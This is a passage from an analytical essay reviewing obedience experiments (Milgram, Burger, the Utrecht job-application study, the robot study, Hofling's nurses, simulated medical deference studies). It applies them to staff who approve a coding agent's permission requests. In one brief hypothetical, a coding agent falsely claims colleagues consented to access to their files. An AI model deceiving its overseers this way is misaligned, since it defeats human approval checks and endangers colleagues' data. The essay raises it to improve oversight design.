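- So do the telephone condition (22.5%) and the condition with disagreeing experimenters, if one uses the count in which nobody went to 450 volts.
- All four together also average 11.25%.

All four conditions removed other pressures to obey as well as the confrontation with the experimenter. In the first two, the experimenter never told the participant to go higher, so there was no order from him to refuse. In the regression by Nick Haslam and colleagues, the feature that covers these two conditions lowered the odds of obedience more than any other. When the experimenters disagreed, the participant had one of them on his side. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, he couldn't check what the participant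 did. Weaker orders, an ally and less surveillance could therefore explain much of the gap in obedience, even if participants didn't dread confrontation.

Obedience was also low in some conditions where the participant had to refuse the experimenter in person. It was 30% when he had to hold the learner's hand on the plate and 15% when the learner was a friend or relative. A defender of the confrontation explanation can reasonably answer that people will accept an unpleasant confrontation when they have a strong enough reason, and that in the condition with two defiant peers (10%), somebody else had already confronted the experimenter. But these answers imply that the wish to avoid confrontation was only one of several influences on obedience and doesn't explain the whole series of experiments by itself.

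Künstler's own interpretation emphasises rules more than embarrassment. The experimenter states the rule for raising the shocks before the first one, and the participant accepts it by starting. From then on, the rule requires each shock without the experimenter having to demand it. The experimenter can release the participant from the rule, but with each prod he tells the participant that he won't. Künstler calls this a research programme and not yet a theory. It would explain why some people needed no urging, including one man in the hand-on-plate condition who gave every shock without a single prod.

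### One switch at a time

In 1981, Steven Gilbert pointed to the gradual increase in shocks as a possible reason participants continued. The first switch on the generator gives 15 volts, which signals a mistake to the learner and hardly hurts. Each later switch is only slightly stronger than the one before, so a participant who has just given 195 volts has trouble explaining why 210 is unacceptable.

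Milgram deliberately made the shocks escalate. Russell (2024) recounts in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* that Milgram wanted his first official experiment to produce as much obedience as possible, and that he counted the escalating shocks among the "binding factors" that would keep participants from quitting. Salespeople and psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have granted a small request become more likely to grant a large one. In a late pilot where participants could neither see nor hear the learner, almost all of them continued to the final shock. Milgram found this result too uniform to be useful, so he had the learner pound on the wall.

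Of the participants who went past 150 volts, 79% continued to the end. This fits the small-steps explanation, but it would also fit if the learner's first demand to leave, at 150 volts, separated people who were willing to disobey from people who weren't. Milgram never varied the steps, so his data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Dolinski and Grzyb ran an experiment on this question in 2016, comparing one serious shock with a graded series, and another in 2021. In their 2025 article, they list small steps among several explanations but defend the agentic state.

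Other experiments show that high compliance does not require gradual escalation. In Caspar's procedure, the experimenter sets the shock strength to suit the victim beforehand and keeps it constant. Of about 800 volunteers Caspar had tested, 27 disobeyed, only 21 of them to spare the other person. However, the shocks were mild and the victims had agreed to them, so people may have seen little reason to refuse.

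Gradual steps are also not enough to make most people comply. All of Götz and colleagues' participants started with coffee beans and a paper crane before being asked to grind beetles. Of those the experimenter simply instructed to go on, 22 of 23 ground the beetles, compared with 7 of 22 when he reminded them that the decision was theirs. In both groups, he told anyone who hesitated that he himself was responsible, so his offer to take the blame didn't get most people to comply once he had also told them they could decline.

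### What the prods show

The explanations make different predictions about the four prods. The agentic state explanation seems to predict that a plain order would work best. The only plain order was the fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on", and it nearly always failed. In Burger's replication, every participant who heard it refused to continue.

Alexander Haslam and his colleagues take this as evidence for engaged followership. In their view, being told "The experiment requires that you continue" makes the participant a partner in a shared project, while an order puts him in conflict with the experimenter. Künstler goes further, doubting that obedience to authority was measured at all in experiments where orders failed.

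*Shock Treatment* acknowledges that participants heard the fourth prod, a direct order, only after resisting the first three, so they might have refused whatever came next. A fair test gives different prods to different people. Reicher, Haslam and Birney ran one in 2014 and found that the order was the least effective prod. Grzyb and Dolinski object that the participants, who were online and attributing bad qualities to groups of people, faced no moral dilemma or real pressure. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter, describes an analysis by Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) in which compliance fell as the prods became more forceful. That result has the same problem as the first, because the more forceful prods were given only to people who had resisted the earlier ones.

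Grzyb and Dolinski also defend the agentic state. They argue that the success of mild prods proves little, because a subordinate can hear "please continue" from a professor as a command. They add that "you have no other choice" contradicted a promise that participants could withdraw at any time, which would anger anyone. The second point applies better to modern replications than to Milgram's original study. Grzyb and Dolinski told their own participants at least three times that they could leave, whereas critics have long accused Milgram of denying people that right.

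Orders don't always fail. One participant in Götz and colleagues' beetle study balked at first, then complied after being told, "Follow my instructions. I am responsible." But this is only one person, who may have responded to the offer to take the blame rather than to the order. The safest reading of the evidence is that polite requests and appeals to the task kept many hesitant people going, and that a blunt order rarely moved anyone who had held out against them. A gatekeeper watching only for bullying would have missed most of the pressure in Milgram's laboratory.

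The experimenter used another tactic that Milgram never published. Gibson found three sessions in the voice-feedback condition in which a participant tried to stop and the experimenter left the room, apparently to speak to the learner. He then returned and assured the participant that the learner was willing or able to go on. This deception targeted the participant's reason for refusing rather than his deference. A coding agent would do the same if it falsely reported, "I've checked with the colleagues whose files these are, and they don't mind."

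### How far to trust the experiments

Gibson's discovery is part of a wider problem with the experimenter's conduct. The experimenter repeated prods, used them out of order or put them in his own words, and Gibson later counted five others that Milgram never reported. Gina Perry, who also studied the recordings, found that the experimenter stopped after the fourth prod in the early conditions but grew more insistent later. He urged one participant in the all-female condition to continue 26 times. The 65% obedience rate in that condition is therefore poor evidence that women obeyed as readily as men, because the women may have faced more pressure.

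This drift makes early and late conditions hard to compare, but it undermines some results less than others. Milgram ran the condition with friends and relatives last. If the experimenter was pressing harder by then, the 15% obedience rate is, if anything, higher than the original script would have produced.

A more basic doubt is whether participants believed the shocks were real. Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued in 1968 that people would assume a university could not let anyone come to serious harm. Milgram answered that 80.1% of participants later said they had "fully" or "probably" believed the shocks were real. In 2020, Perry, Augustine Brannigan and colleagues reanalysed the archived data on belief. Götz and colleagues summarise the result as showing that sceptical participants gave stronger shocks on average than believers.

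Some of the participants counted as obedient in the table of conditions must therefore have thought they were hurting nobody. How many is uncertain, partly because participants described their beliefs afterwards, when those who had gone to 450 volts had good reason to remember doubting that the shocks were real. Künstler adds that disbelief alone doesn't explain why someone would continue with an experiment they thought was fake instead of leaving.

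Russell has a better reply. Because the wall kept participants from checking, those who doubted the shocks were only guessing, and by continuing they risked another man's safety. One man whose friend was in the chair said he didn't believe in the shocks. When the experimenter suggested that in that case he might as well finish, he answered, "I can't take that chance." On this view the experiments measured willingness to risk harming someone on a hunch, which is less dramatic than willingness to torture but closer to the position of an employee who clicks "allow" because he assumes the company would have blocked anything dangerous.

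### What each explanation would have a designer change

If people continue because they have handed over responsibility, the gatekeeper has to stay responsible for the decision. The employee deciding about the home directory could approve under their own name and write down their own reason. They should treat any assurance that IT or the agent will answer for problems as a warning sign.

Engaged followership implies that the choice of gatekeeper matters. An employee who badly wants the website launched already shares the agent's goal, and a polite message about what the launch requires may be enough to persuade them. Someone outside the project would be a better gatekeeper, especially someone whose own salary is in the spreadsheet. Naming the people whose files are at risk might also help, for the same reason that bringing the learner closer reduced obedience.

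If people comply because refusing means confrontation, an organisation should let them refuse without arguing with the requester. If they comply because each step is small, it should stop judging each request only against the previous one. For example, the approval prompt could show everything the agent has gained access to since the morning, next to what the employee agreed to at the start.

These remedies can work against each other. Making an employee personally answerable for the project's result might strengthen their sense of responsibility but also their commitment to the launch. Reminding people that the choice is free had a large effect in the beetle experiment, is easy to do, and is compatible with all four explanations, though nobody in that experiment had a deadline or a job at stake.

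The explanations' predictions differ most for an AI agent that communicates only through text. If Milgram's participants continued mainly because they dreaded confronting the experimenter, an employee overseeing such an agent should feel much less pressure, because closing a chat window offends nobody. The pressure should remain if participants continued mainly because they believed in the work, since the employee and the agent still share a project, such as building a website.

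## Later obedience experiments with dissenting peers, legal liability and a robot in charge

After Milgram, psychologists had trouble testing these explanations because ethics boards discouraged or blocked new versions of his experiment. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, was the first close one in the United States for several decades, according to Elms (2009), a former research assistant of Milgram's. Burger got his version approved by ending the session early. A Dutch team had earlier kept the orders but replaced the shocks with another kind of harm. In both cases "obeyed" means something different from pressing the 450-volt switch, so the rates can't be compared directly with Milgram's 65%.

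### Burger's stop at 150 volts

Burger repeated Milgram's condition 5, in which the learner mentions heart trouble, but only as far as the tenth switch. After that shock, the learner demands to be let out for the first time. The experimenter used the usual prods on anyone who hesitated. Burger counted participants as continuing if they moved on to the next question. The experimenter then ended the session, before the screams that come later in Milgram's script.

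The early stop is useful because 150 volts was where Milgram's participants were most likely to quit, as Packer found, and most of those who went past it in condition 5 finished. If Burger's participants would have behaved the same way, one can estimate how many of them would have gone to 450 volts:

- 28 of Burger's 40 participants were willing to continue, which is 70%.
- 26 of Milgram's 33 went on to the end, which is 79%.
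- 79% of 70% is 55%, or about 22 people out of 40.

Both percentages come from small groups, so allowing for sampling error, the estimate could be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. It also assumes that people who heard the learner protest in the 2000s would have been as likely to finish as men from New Haven in 1961, and no one can check that without running the part of the experiment that Burger cut. Elms had this in mind when he asked how far Burger had replicated Milgram, as the title of Burger's paper puts it.

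Miller (2009), in *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram”*, calls Burger's obedience rate high and comparable to Milgram's. In Burger's version, 28 of 40 participants continued, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's. That is a drop of 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 31-point drop to a 6-point rise. The data are therefore consistent with both the popular conclusion that people obey as much as they ever did and a substantial decline.

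Burger screened his volunteers much more strictly than Milgram had. His staff first turned people away by telephone if they had certain health problems or had taken more than a couple of psychology courses. Clinical psychologists then interviewed the others and excluded more than a third of them, mainly because the session might harm them. Burger told the remaining volunteers three times that they could stop and keep their $50.

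These precautions could have biased the result in either direction. Grzyb and Dolinski argue that stress makes people more likely to refuse, because refusing ends the stress. If they are right, removing the most anxious volunteers raised the obedience rate. The reminders that people could leave probably lowered it. Nobody has measured the size of either effect in Burger's experiment, so an employer can't correct for them when predicting how its own staff would behave.

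### When one peer refuses

In a second condition, Burger added a dissenter, an accomplice posing as another volunteer. The accomplice acted as the first teacher, asking the questions and pressing the switches while the participant sat alongside. After the 90-volt shock, the accomplice refused to go on, and the experimenter asked the participant to take over. Nineteen of 30 participants (63.3%) continued past 150 volts, compared with 28 of 40 (70%) without the dissenter.

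Miller writes that the defiant accomplice "failed to significantly reduce obedience". That is accurate, but it is easy to misread as saying that one dissenter has no effect. The rates differ by 6.7 points, and the uncertainty about that difference comes from adding up the uncertainty in both groups:

- The standard error of a rate p in a group of n people is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. Its square is 0.70 × 0.30/40, or 0.0053, for the group without a dissenter, and 0.633 × 0.367/30, or 0.0077, for the group with one.
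- The two squares add up to 0.0130, whose square root is 0.114, or 11.4 points.
- The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the difference, which is 22.3 points. It therefore runs from about −16 to +29.

This range includes both a dissenter who makes people 16 percentage points more likely to continue and one who makes them 29 points less likely, an effect large enough to be useful to a security team. With groups this small, Burger had a good chance (about 80%) of getting a statistically significant result only if one dissenter lowered the rate from 70% to below 40%. Detecting a 20-point drop with the same reliability takes about 90 people in each group.

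In Milgram's condition 7, with two dissenters, only 4 of 40 participants (10%) went to the end, whereas 63% of Burger's were willing to continue past 150 volts, where he stopped the experiment. The different stopping points explain part of this contrast. Milgram's first accomplice walked away at 150 volts and his second at 210, so a participant could hesitate at 150, go on, and then quit when the second man left. Milgram counted that person as defiant, but Burger would have counted the same person as continuing. The two percentages therefore measure different things and may conflict much less than they seem to.

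The dissenters also behaved differently, in at least three ways that could matter:

| | Milgram's condition 7 | Burger's version |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Two | One |
| Timing | At 150 and 210 volts, once the learner had demanded to leave | At 90 volts, when the learner had only grunted |
| Manner | Both left their places, and the second said he would not shock the man against his will | Voiced doubt, then declined to go on |

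A participant can put one refusal down to a nervous temperament, but that is harder when a second person refuses as well. Timing seems at least as important to whether participants follow a dissenter, because one who quits over a grunt hasn't given them a reason that will still apply at 150 volts. By then, Burger's participants had pressed several switches themselves after the refusal. Milgram's first dissenter left just when the learner's demand had given everybody a reason to stop. The dissenter's wording may also matter. If a dissenter says they don't feel able to continue, a participant may put that down to the dissenter's nerves, whereas "against his will" is an objection to the experiment.

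The small-steps explanation would predict more refusals in Burger's version, because his participants hadn't pressed any of the first six switches and so had less past behavior to stay consistent with. Most of them continued anyway, although many presumably told themselves that the other teacher had lost heart.

No experiment using Milgram's procedure has separately varied the number of dissenters and the timing and manner of their objections, so we can only guess which of these matters. If timing matters, a colleague's general unease about the coding agent, voiced at the start of the project, will have little effect when the agent later asks the employee for access to the home directory. An objection to that specific request, made while the employee is deciding and with a reason ("our salaries are in there"), would be closer to what Milgram's dissenters did.

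### Spoiling a job application

Milgram had tested dissenting peers with only one task. Two psychologists in Utrecht, Meeus and Raaijmakers (1986), added a second in *Administrative Obedience*. They wanted to study a form of harm more typical of modern life than electric shocks. The victim was an actor, whom participants believed to be an unemployed man taking a test at the laboratory that would decide whether he got a job.

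As part of a research project, the experimenter told participants to disturb the applicant during the test with a series of prepared remarks about how badly he was doing. The applicant became more and more upset, objected to the remarks, failed the test and stayed unemployed. More than 90% of the participants carried out the orders, although they considered them unfair and disliked the task.

This experiment is closer to office work than any of Milgram's. The participant harms someone by saying words from a list, and the harm is a lost job that the participant will never see. An employee who approves a bad request from an AI agent is usually in a similar position, because they don't see or hear anyone suffer when a contract leaks or a stranger reads a colleague's salary. Meeus and Raaijmakers point out that obedience was higher than in Milgram's comparable experiment. This may be because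 the harm was remote and verbal, but the two experiments also differed in country, decade and participants, so the comparison can't establish that.

Most of the Utrecht participants judged the orders unfair but still carried them out against the applicant. Training employees to recognise improper requests therefore solves only part of the problem.

Obedience did fall when the experimenter was absent and when two peers rebelled, by amounts that Meeus and Raaijmakers describe as comparable to those in Milgram's experiments. The result with rebelling peers is better evidence about dissent than the regression on Milgram's data, because it comes from a different team using different participants and a different task. It also makes it less likely that Milgram's condition 7 was a fluke of his script. Both experiments that found a clear effect used two rebels, while Burger's, which found none, used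 one. This gives some support to the idea that the number of rebels matters, but there are only three experiments, and Burger's was too small to rule out a large effect.

In later work, the Utrecht team made participants legally liable for any damage the applicant suffered, and obedience also dropped. Milgram's theory of the agentic state predicts this, because liability returns to participants the responsibility that the experimenter had seemed to bear. A simpler explanation is that participants may have stopped to avoid paying damages, whether or not they felt responsible for the applicant.

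The two readings lead to different approval procedures. If people refuse because they feel responsible, requiring a signature and a written reason may be enough. If they refuse because they fear having to pay, a signature with no consequences will achieve little, and one with serious consequences will make employees refuse harmless requests too. The Utrecht participants received no harmless orders, so all their refusals count as successes. In an office, most of a coding agent's requests are legitimate, so an employee who refuses everything is also failing at the job.

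### Teaching the learner before testing him

In their teaching experiment, Grzyb and Dolinski tried to make participants feel responsible without threatening them. The tenth switch was pressed by 31 of 40 teachers and 36 of 40 examiners, a difference of 12.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +28. Much like Burger's result for the single dissenter, this difference is not significant but is compatible with a useful effect.

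The difference was significant for prods (p = 0.025), with a median of 0.5 for teachers and 0 for examiners. In a group of 40, the median lies halfway between the 20th and 21st values. Prods come in whole numbers, so for teachers the 20th value was 0 and the 21st was 1, which means that exactly half of them needed at least one prod. Fewer than half of the examiners did.

Refusing meant resisting all four prods, so the nine teachers who refused are among the 20 who needed prodding. The other 11 hesitated, heard one or more of the scripted sentences and then pressed all ten switches. More than half of the teachers who showed any reluctance were talked out of it, by a man who offered them no new information. (The count of prods also partly repeats the count of refusals, since everyone who refused added four to it. It is not a wholly separate piece of evidence that teaching changed people's behaviour.)

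Grzyb and Dolinski argue that some of those who hesitated would have refused later if the session had gone on. Most of the people who quit in Milgram's sessions had needed prodding first. The argument is plausible, especially given where the experiment stopped. To reduce stress, they removed the learner's demand to be let out after the tenth shock, so their participants heard only grunts and cries of pain. A real effect of teaching might well have shown up at that demand, but it might not have, and refusals that participants had no chance to make can't be counted as evidence.

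The teachers had also spent eight minutes working with the learner, while the examiners had not, so familiarity could explain the difference just as well as responsibility. Grzyb and Dolinski think this is unlikely, because participants in other short versions of Milgram's experiment had filled in questionnaires with the learner, and sometimes chatted with him, without obeying any less. They accept that settling the question would require another group, who would do a crossword or jigsaw with the learner before examining him.

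### Orders from a robot

Grzyb, Dolinski and Konrad Maj, their colleague at SWPS University in Poland, ran another short version in which 20 participants took orders from a robot and 20 from a human professor. Science in Poland, a news service of the Polish Press Agency, reports that 18 of the 20 people in each group (90%) pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth. Maj believes it was the first experiment to show that people will hurt another person because a robot tells them to.

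Ninety percent is less striking than it sounds. Burger's participants had to be willing to go on *after* the learner demanded release, and participants in the Polish experiments only had to press the switch that comes before. In Milgram's first condition, where the learner made no sound until 300 volts, all 40 men got past the tenth switch. The results with a stopping point at or near 150 volts are easier to compare side by side:

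| Experiment | What counted as obeying | Number | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, condition 5 | Going on after the 150-volt protest | 33 of 40 | 82.5% | 67–93% |
| Burger, no dissenter | Going on after the 150-volt protest | 28 of 40 | 70% | 53–83% |
| Burger, one dissenter | Going on after the 150-volt protest | 19 of 30 | 63.3% | 44–80% |
| Grzyb and Dolinski, examiners | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 36 of 40 | 90% | 76–97% |
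| Grzyb and Dolinski, teachers | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 31 of 40 | 77.5% | 62–89% |
| Professor gives orders | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |
| Robot gives orders | Pressing the 150-volt switch | 18 of 20 | 90% | 68–99% |

Identical obedience rates in two groups of 20 don't show that a robot has the same authority as a professor. The 95% interval for the difference reaches about 20 points in each direction, so the robot could have considerably less authority and still match the professor by chance. The experiment could hardly show that the robot had much more authority, because the professor's rate was 90% and the robot's could be at most ten points higher. A fairer test would use a version in which about half the participants obey the professor, so that the robot's rate could be much higher or much lower.

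Even with larger groups, the design could not show whether a participant who pressed the eighth switch was obeying the robot or trusting the people who had put it there. Participants had answered an advertisement for a study and come to a university, where the robot followed a script that human researchers had written. Separating the two explanations would require a group that received the same instructions from something with no claim to authority, such as a printed card or a recorded voice. Obedience was lower when Milgram's experimenter left only recorded instructions, which suggests that the source of the instructions would matter.

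The experiment offers a little evidence on whether Milgram's participants continued because they dreaded being rude to the experimenter. It should be easier to refuse a robot than a professor of about fifty, so if embarrassment were the main reason people obeyed, we would expect more of them to refuse the robot. They didn't, but the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points, and some people are polite to machines. The learner also hadn't yet said anything that would give participants much reason to put up with the embarrassment of refusing.

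Maj suggests that robots should warn people that robots can make mistakes, and that schools should teach children not to trust them unconditionally. The experiment tested neither remedy. Both address excessive trust in the machine, which experiments on advice from machines have studied more directly. But if participants were trusting the university behind the robot, a warning about the robot's errors would not address that trust. The same doubt applies to the coding agent, since an employee may trust it mainly because their company installed it.

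## Nurses given unsafe orders by a doctor

The participants in all these experiments had come to a laboratory and knew that researchers were running the session, so they may have trusted the university not to let anyone get hurt. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues removed that reassurance in a study published in 1966. They telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital who didn't know about the experiment. As far as the nurses could tell, a doctor was ordering a drug for one of their patients, and they were gatekeepers because the patient would get the drug only if they fetched it and gave it.

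### A telephone call at night

Simply Psychology's online teaching article *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the procedure. The caller introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department and asked the nurse to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but he told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were harmless. A hidden observer stopped each trial when the nurse approached the patient with the drug or began to contact another professional, and otherwise after ten minutes.

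The nurse had four separate grounds for refusing:

- The nurse had never met Dr Smith and couldn't confirm that he was a doctor.
- Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone instruction.
- The drug was not on the ward's stock list.
- The dose was twice the maximum on the label.

Any one of these would have been enough reason to refuse, and none of them took specialist knowledge. Yet 21 of the 22 nurses (95.5%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 99.9%) set out to give the drug. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. The observer stepped in before any patient got a pill, so a few of the 21 might still have changed their minds at the bedside.

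Dr Smith applied very little pressure. He made one request, with a reason for the hurry, and had no series of prods. He also gave the order by telephone, and in Milgram's laboratory obedience fell sharply when the experimenter did the same. The two tasks are too different to compare the rates directly. But the nurses were used to doctors telephoning, so the caller's absence gave them no particular reason for suspicion.

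In interviews afterwards, the nurses said that many doctors habitually gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Staff routinely broke the rule against telephone orders and usually nothing happened, so the rule was a weak warning. A permission prompt that appears forty times a day, nearly always for something harmless, is likely to become a weak warning in the same way.

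### Missing the dose and trusting it

The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour of the call. According to an earlier version of Simply Psychology's article, 11 of the 21 nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was over the limit and 10 had not. Those who had noticed assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe.

So ten nurses failed to check, while eleven saw the problem and deferred to the doctor. The patient would have got the same overdose in both cases, but the hospital would need a different remedy for each. A nurse who missed the limit needs to see it at the right moment, for instance on a form that asks for the maximum dose and the ordered dose side by side. The form wouldn't help a nurse who knows that the dose is double the maximum and thinks the doctor has a reason. That nurse needs a way to check with somebody other than the caller whether there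 is a reason, and permission to withhold the drug until then.

The employee with the coding agent can fail in both ways too. If they click "allow" without reading which folder the agent requested, a clearer prompt might save the files. But larger type won't help if they read "entire home directory" and assume the agent knows what it needs.

People may defer to someone because they trust that person's expertise or because they are reluctant to cross them. Hofling's nurses mentioned both reasons, saying that they assumed the dose was safe and that they knew how doctors reacted to a refusal. *Facing hierarchy* also found both in a study of eight residents (doctors in specialist training), whose supervising physician backed a wrong decision during a simulated birth. One resident reasoned that supervisors have more clinical experience. Another admitted not challenging the decision because the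 supervisor was on the staff and the resident was only in training. A more senior resident whom the participants knew played the supervisor, but the role still carried authority.

The split between 10 and 11 is uncertain. With 21 people, the 95% interval for the share who noticed runs from about 30% to 74%. The nurses also gave their accounts after learning that they had nearly given an overdose, and JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, reports that they felt embarrassment, guilt and mild anxiety. Some may have said they overlooked the label rather than admit they had read it and gone ahead. Others may have noticed nothing and supplied a reason later. An observer's record of whether each nurse looked at the label would have been better evidence than the interviews.

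### Rank and Jacobson's three changes

In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published a second telephone experiment, with 18 hospital nurses. The caller again ordered an overdose, but he used the name of a physician the nurses knew, and the drug was Valium, a familiar sedative. The nurses could also consult their colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 (11.1%, 95% interval 1.4% to 35%) prepared to give the dose.

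That interval doesn't come near the one for Hofling's nurses, so chance can't explain the difference. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, and each could have mattered in more than one way:

- **The drug.** A nurse who gives Valium every week may recognise a dangerous dose without reading the label, which deals with the failure to check. The nurse can also tell the doctor what an overdose would do. Rank and Jacobson thought this gave nurses a stronger justification for refusing.
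- **The name.** A nurse who knows the doctor can judge whether the order sounds like him, or can ring him back. On the other hand, a doctor who works in the building can make a nurse's life harder than a stranger can, so the familiar name could even have *raised* compliance.
- **The colleagues.** Another nurse might spot the error, or might only confirm that refusing is reasonable.

Hofling tested a set-up with none of the three features, Rank and Jacobson tested one with all three, and nobody has tested the six combinations in between. The familiar drug alone could account for the whole drop in compliance, and so could being able to consult colleagues. Or perhaps no single change would have had much effect, and nurses refused because they both knew the drug and had someone to confirm their judgement. The two studies also took place more than a decade apart.

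JoVE attributes the drop in compliance to the chance to talk with others, though other explanations are possible. Hofling's nurses were not completely cut off either, because the observer had instructions for what to do if a nurse began to contact another professional. But consulting someone would have delayed a doctor in a desperate hurry, and it was presumably easier in Rank and Jacobson's version.

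An experiment with 20 nurses in each of the eight set-ups would need 160 nurses. It could estimate the average effect of each feature by comparing the 80 nurses who had it with the 80 who didn't, and show whether the features work better together. Without such an experiment, a hospital that wants Rank and Jacobson's result has to copy all three changes. A company that wants the same result for its approval prompts has to do so too, which means the employee would need to understand what the request covers, know who is really asking and have a colleague to turn to.

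### Half of the resuscitation teams

Later researchers mostly moved from real wards to simulations, where they could let the mistake happen. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues studied 48 teams of mixed professions treating a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and ordered the drug procainamide at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Twenty-four of the 48 teams followed the order (50%, 95% interval 35% to 65%).

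Unlike Hofling's nurses, these teams consisted of several professionals in one room who could talk to each other. Half of the teams still gave the wrong treatment, which makes it less likely that the presence of colleagues alone produced Rank and Jacobson's low compliance rate. The comparison is imperfect because the teams were handling an emergency with the physician beside them. A member who thought the dose looked odd also had only seconds to decide whether their memory of the right dose was correct. The recorded outcome doesn't separate teams that didn't know the right dose from teams that knew it and deferred to the physician.

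Teams that challenged the order poorly were more likely to follow it, but this is close to true by definition, because a team that challenges an order successfully doesn't carry it out. A more informative finding is that teams followed the order more often when raters judged the actor playing the physician to be behaving more hierarchically. But Delaloye and colleagues did not assign the actor's manner at random, and an actor may become more commanding with a team that is already giving in. How often teams followed the order also differed between study sites, which could reflect each hospital's culture or differences in how the scene went there.

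Deferring may also save effort. Delaloye's thesis, *An Exploration of Deference Behaviours Exhibited within the Paediatric Resuscitation Environment* (2017), sorts the influences on deference into six groups, including cognition, motivation and the surroundings. It found that staff who deferred could manage their mental load and concentrate on one task. On this account, a busy person who leaves the dose to the senior doctor is dividing up the work, often sensibly. An employee who writes website copy while the agent handles the files is dividing up work in much the same way.

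### Students who could see the danger

The best evidence on deference that isn't explained by a failure to check comes from an experiment in which the error was hard to miss. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2021), Violato, Witschen and colleagues sent 59 students training as respiratory therapists or advanced paramedics, one at a time, to help a senior doctor put a breathing tube into a patient. The doctor was an actor and the patient was a mannequin. The doctor kept trying and failing while the patient's oxygen level fell, and he ignored or brushed off every question and offer of help.

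Violato and colleagues counted only direct challenges, such as telling the doctor to stop or announcing a different course of action. Thirty-eight students (64.4%) made one and 21 (35.6%) did not. The researchers concluded from the recordings that all the students had realised something was wrong and the patient was in danger.

Students who never challenged the doctor still asked questions or made suggestions four times on average, and read the oxygen level aloud five times. Those who did challenge him averaged three of each. Much of that gap arose because sessions without a challenge lasted longer, averaging 123 seconds compared with 77. Per minute, the two groups spoke up about equally often. One student remarked that the tube looked the wrong way round but didn't pursue it.

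These questions all went to the person making the mistake, who could dismiss them. An employee who asks the coding agent "are you sure you need all of that?" has the same problem. The question mainly gives the agent another chance to argue, though it may feel like a check to the employee.

The study differs from Hofling's in one important respect. The doctor didn't need the student's approval and would carry on unless somebody stopped him, so the student was an overseer but not a gatekeeper. Doing nothing was the dangerous choice. For Hofling's nurses, doing nothing was safe, and nearly all of them acted. The four rates below therefore measure different failures:

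| Study | What counted as going along | Number | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofling | Setting out to give the overdose | 21 of 22 nurses | 95.5% | 77–99.9% |
| Rank and Jacobson | Preparing the overdose | 2 of 18 nurses | 11.1% | 1.4–35% |
| Delaloye and colleagues | Following the wrong order | 24 of 48 teams | 50% | 35–65% |
| Violato and colleagues | Never directly challenging the doctor | 21 of 59 students | 35.6% | 24–49% |

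In half of the sessions, an actress played the patient's distraught sister, who questioned the doctor and the student and talked to the patient. The respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor far more often with the sister in the room (17 of 20) than without her (6 of 20), although Violato and colleagues had expected the distraction to make students more obedient. The paramedic students challenged him at high rates in both versions (8 of 9 and 7 of 10).

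The researchers suggest that the sister drew the students' attention to how quickly the patient was deteriorating. She was also a second person with doubts about the doctor, and she spoke for the patient, who couldn't speak. The experiment can't show which of these influenced the students. Still, the effect was large in a trained group, and it resembles what happened when Milgram brought the learner closer.

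A patient's presence doesn't always encourage staff to challenge a leader. In a simulated obstetric case described in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, junior team members also avoided contradicting a leader who was making poor decisions. They most often said this was because the patient was awake and could hear them. They may have wanted to avoid alarming the patient, or just found a respectable reason not to argue.

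The students in Violato's experiment had practised speaking up for patient safety about two weeks before the simulation. "They should have all spoken up," one of the instructors said. A week before the simulation, half the students had also written about how obedience can lead to medical errors and how they would prevent one, but this exercise made no detectable difference.

More specific training may work better. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), anaesthesia residents who had learned particular ways to challenge a supervisor's decision did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only had general teamwork training. Merely declaring a team less hierarchical seems to achieve little. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), most trainees obeyed a supervisor's order to give blood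 to a patient who had explicitly refused it on religious grounds, and most did not question the order even in teams set up to be non-hierarchical. The patient's right to refuse was very clear, so this result is hard to reconcile with Packer's suggestion that people stop when the victim's rights override the authority's orders.

One weakness of simulations is that nobody could die. In Violato's study, the actors also delivered some lines at the wrong moment, and a few handled the equipment badly at first. The instructors who ran the sessions thought the students would have challenged a more forceful doctor less often. If they are right, 36% is too low for a real operating theatre, though a real patient would also have given the students more reason to act.

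### "My responsibility"

Dr Smith promised to sign the form himself, while Violato's doctor explicitly claimed responsibility for the outcome. The instructors told the actor through an earpiece when to say, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here." Some students gave up almost as soon as they heard it and backed away from the bed. Others claimed a share of the responsibility. One replied that everybody was responsible for the patient's condition, and another picked up the ventilation bag and said that the patient was their responsibility as well.

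Of the 49 students who heard the phrase, 28 (57%) went on to challenge the doctor directly and 21 never challenged him. The other ten students all challenged him before he could say it or while he was saying it. Those ten avoided the phrase by challenging early and were probably the most assertive students to begin with, so comparing 57% with 100% doesn't show that the phrase silenced people. To measure its effect, the researchers would have had to decide at random which students would hear it.

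Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, looked for the same effect in real cases. They sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking them to recall the last time they carried out or refused an inappropriate order from a physician. Nurses who complied differed from those who refused in whom they held responsible for the possible harm to the patient, in the direction Milgram's theory of the agentic state predicts. The two groups did not differ significantly in their background or in the circumstances of the incident.

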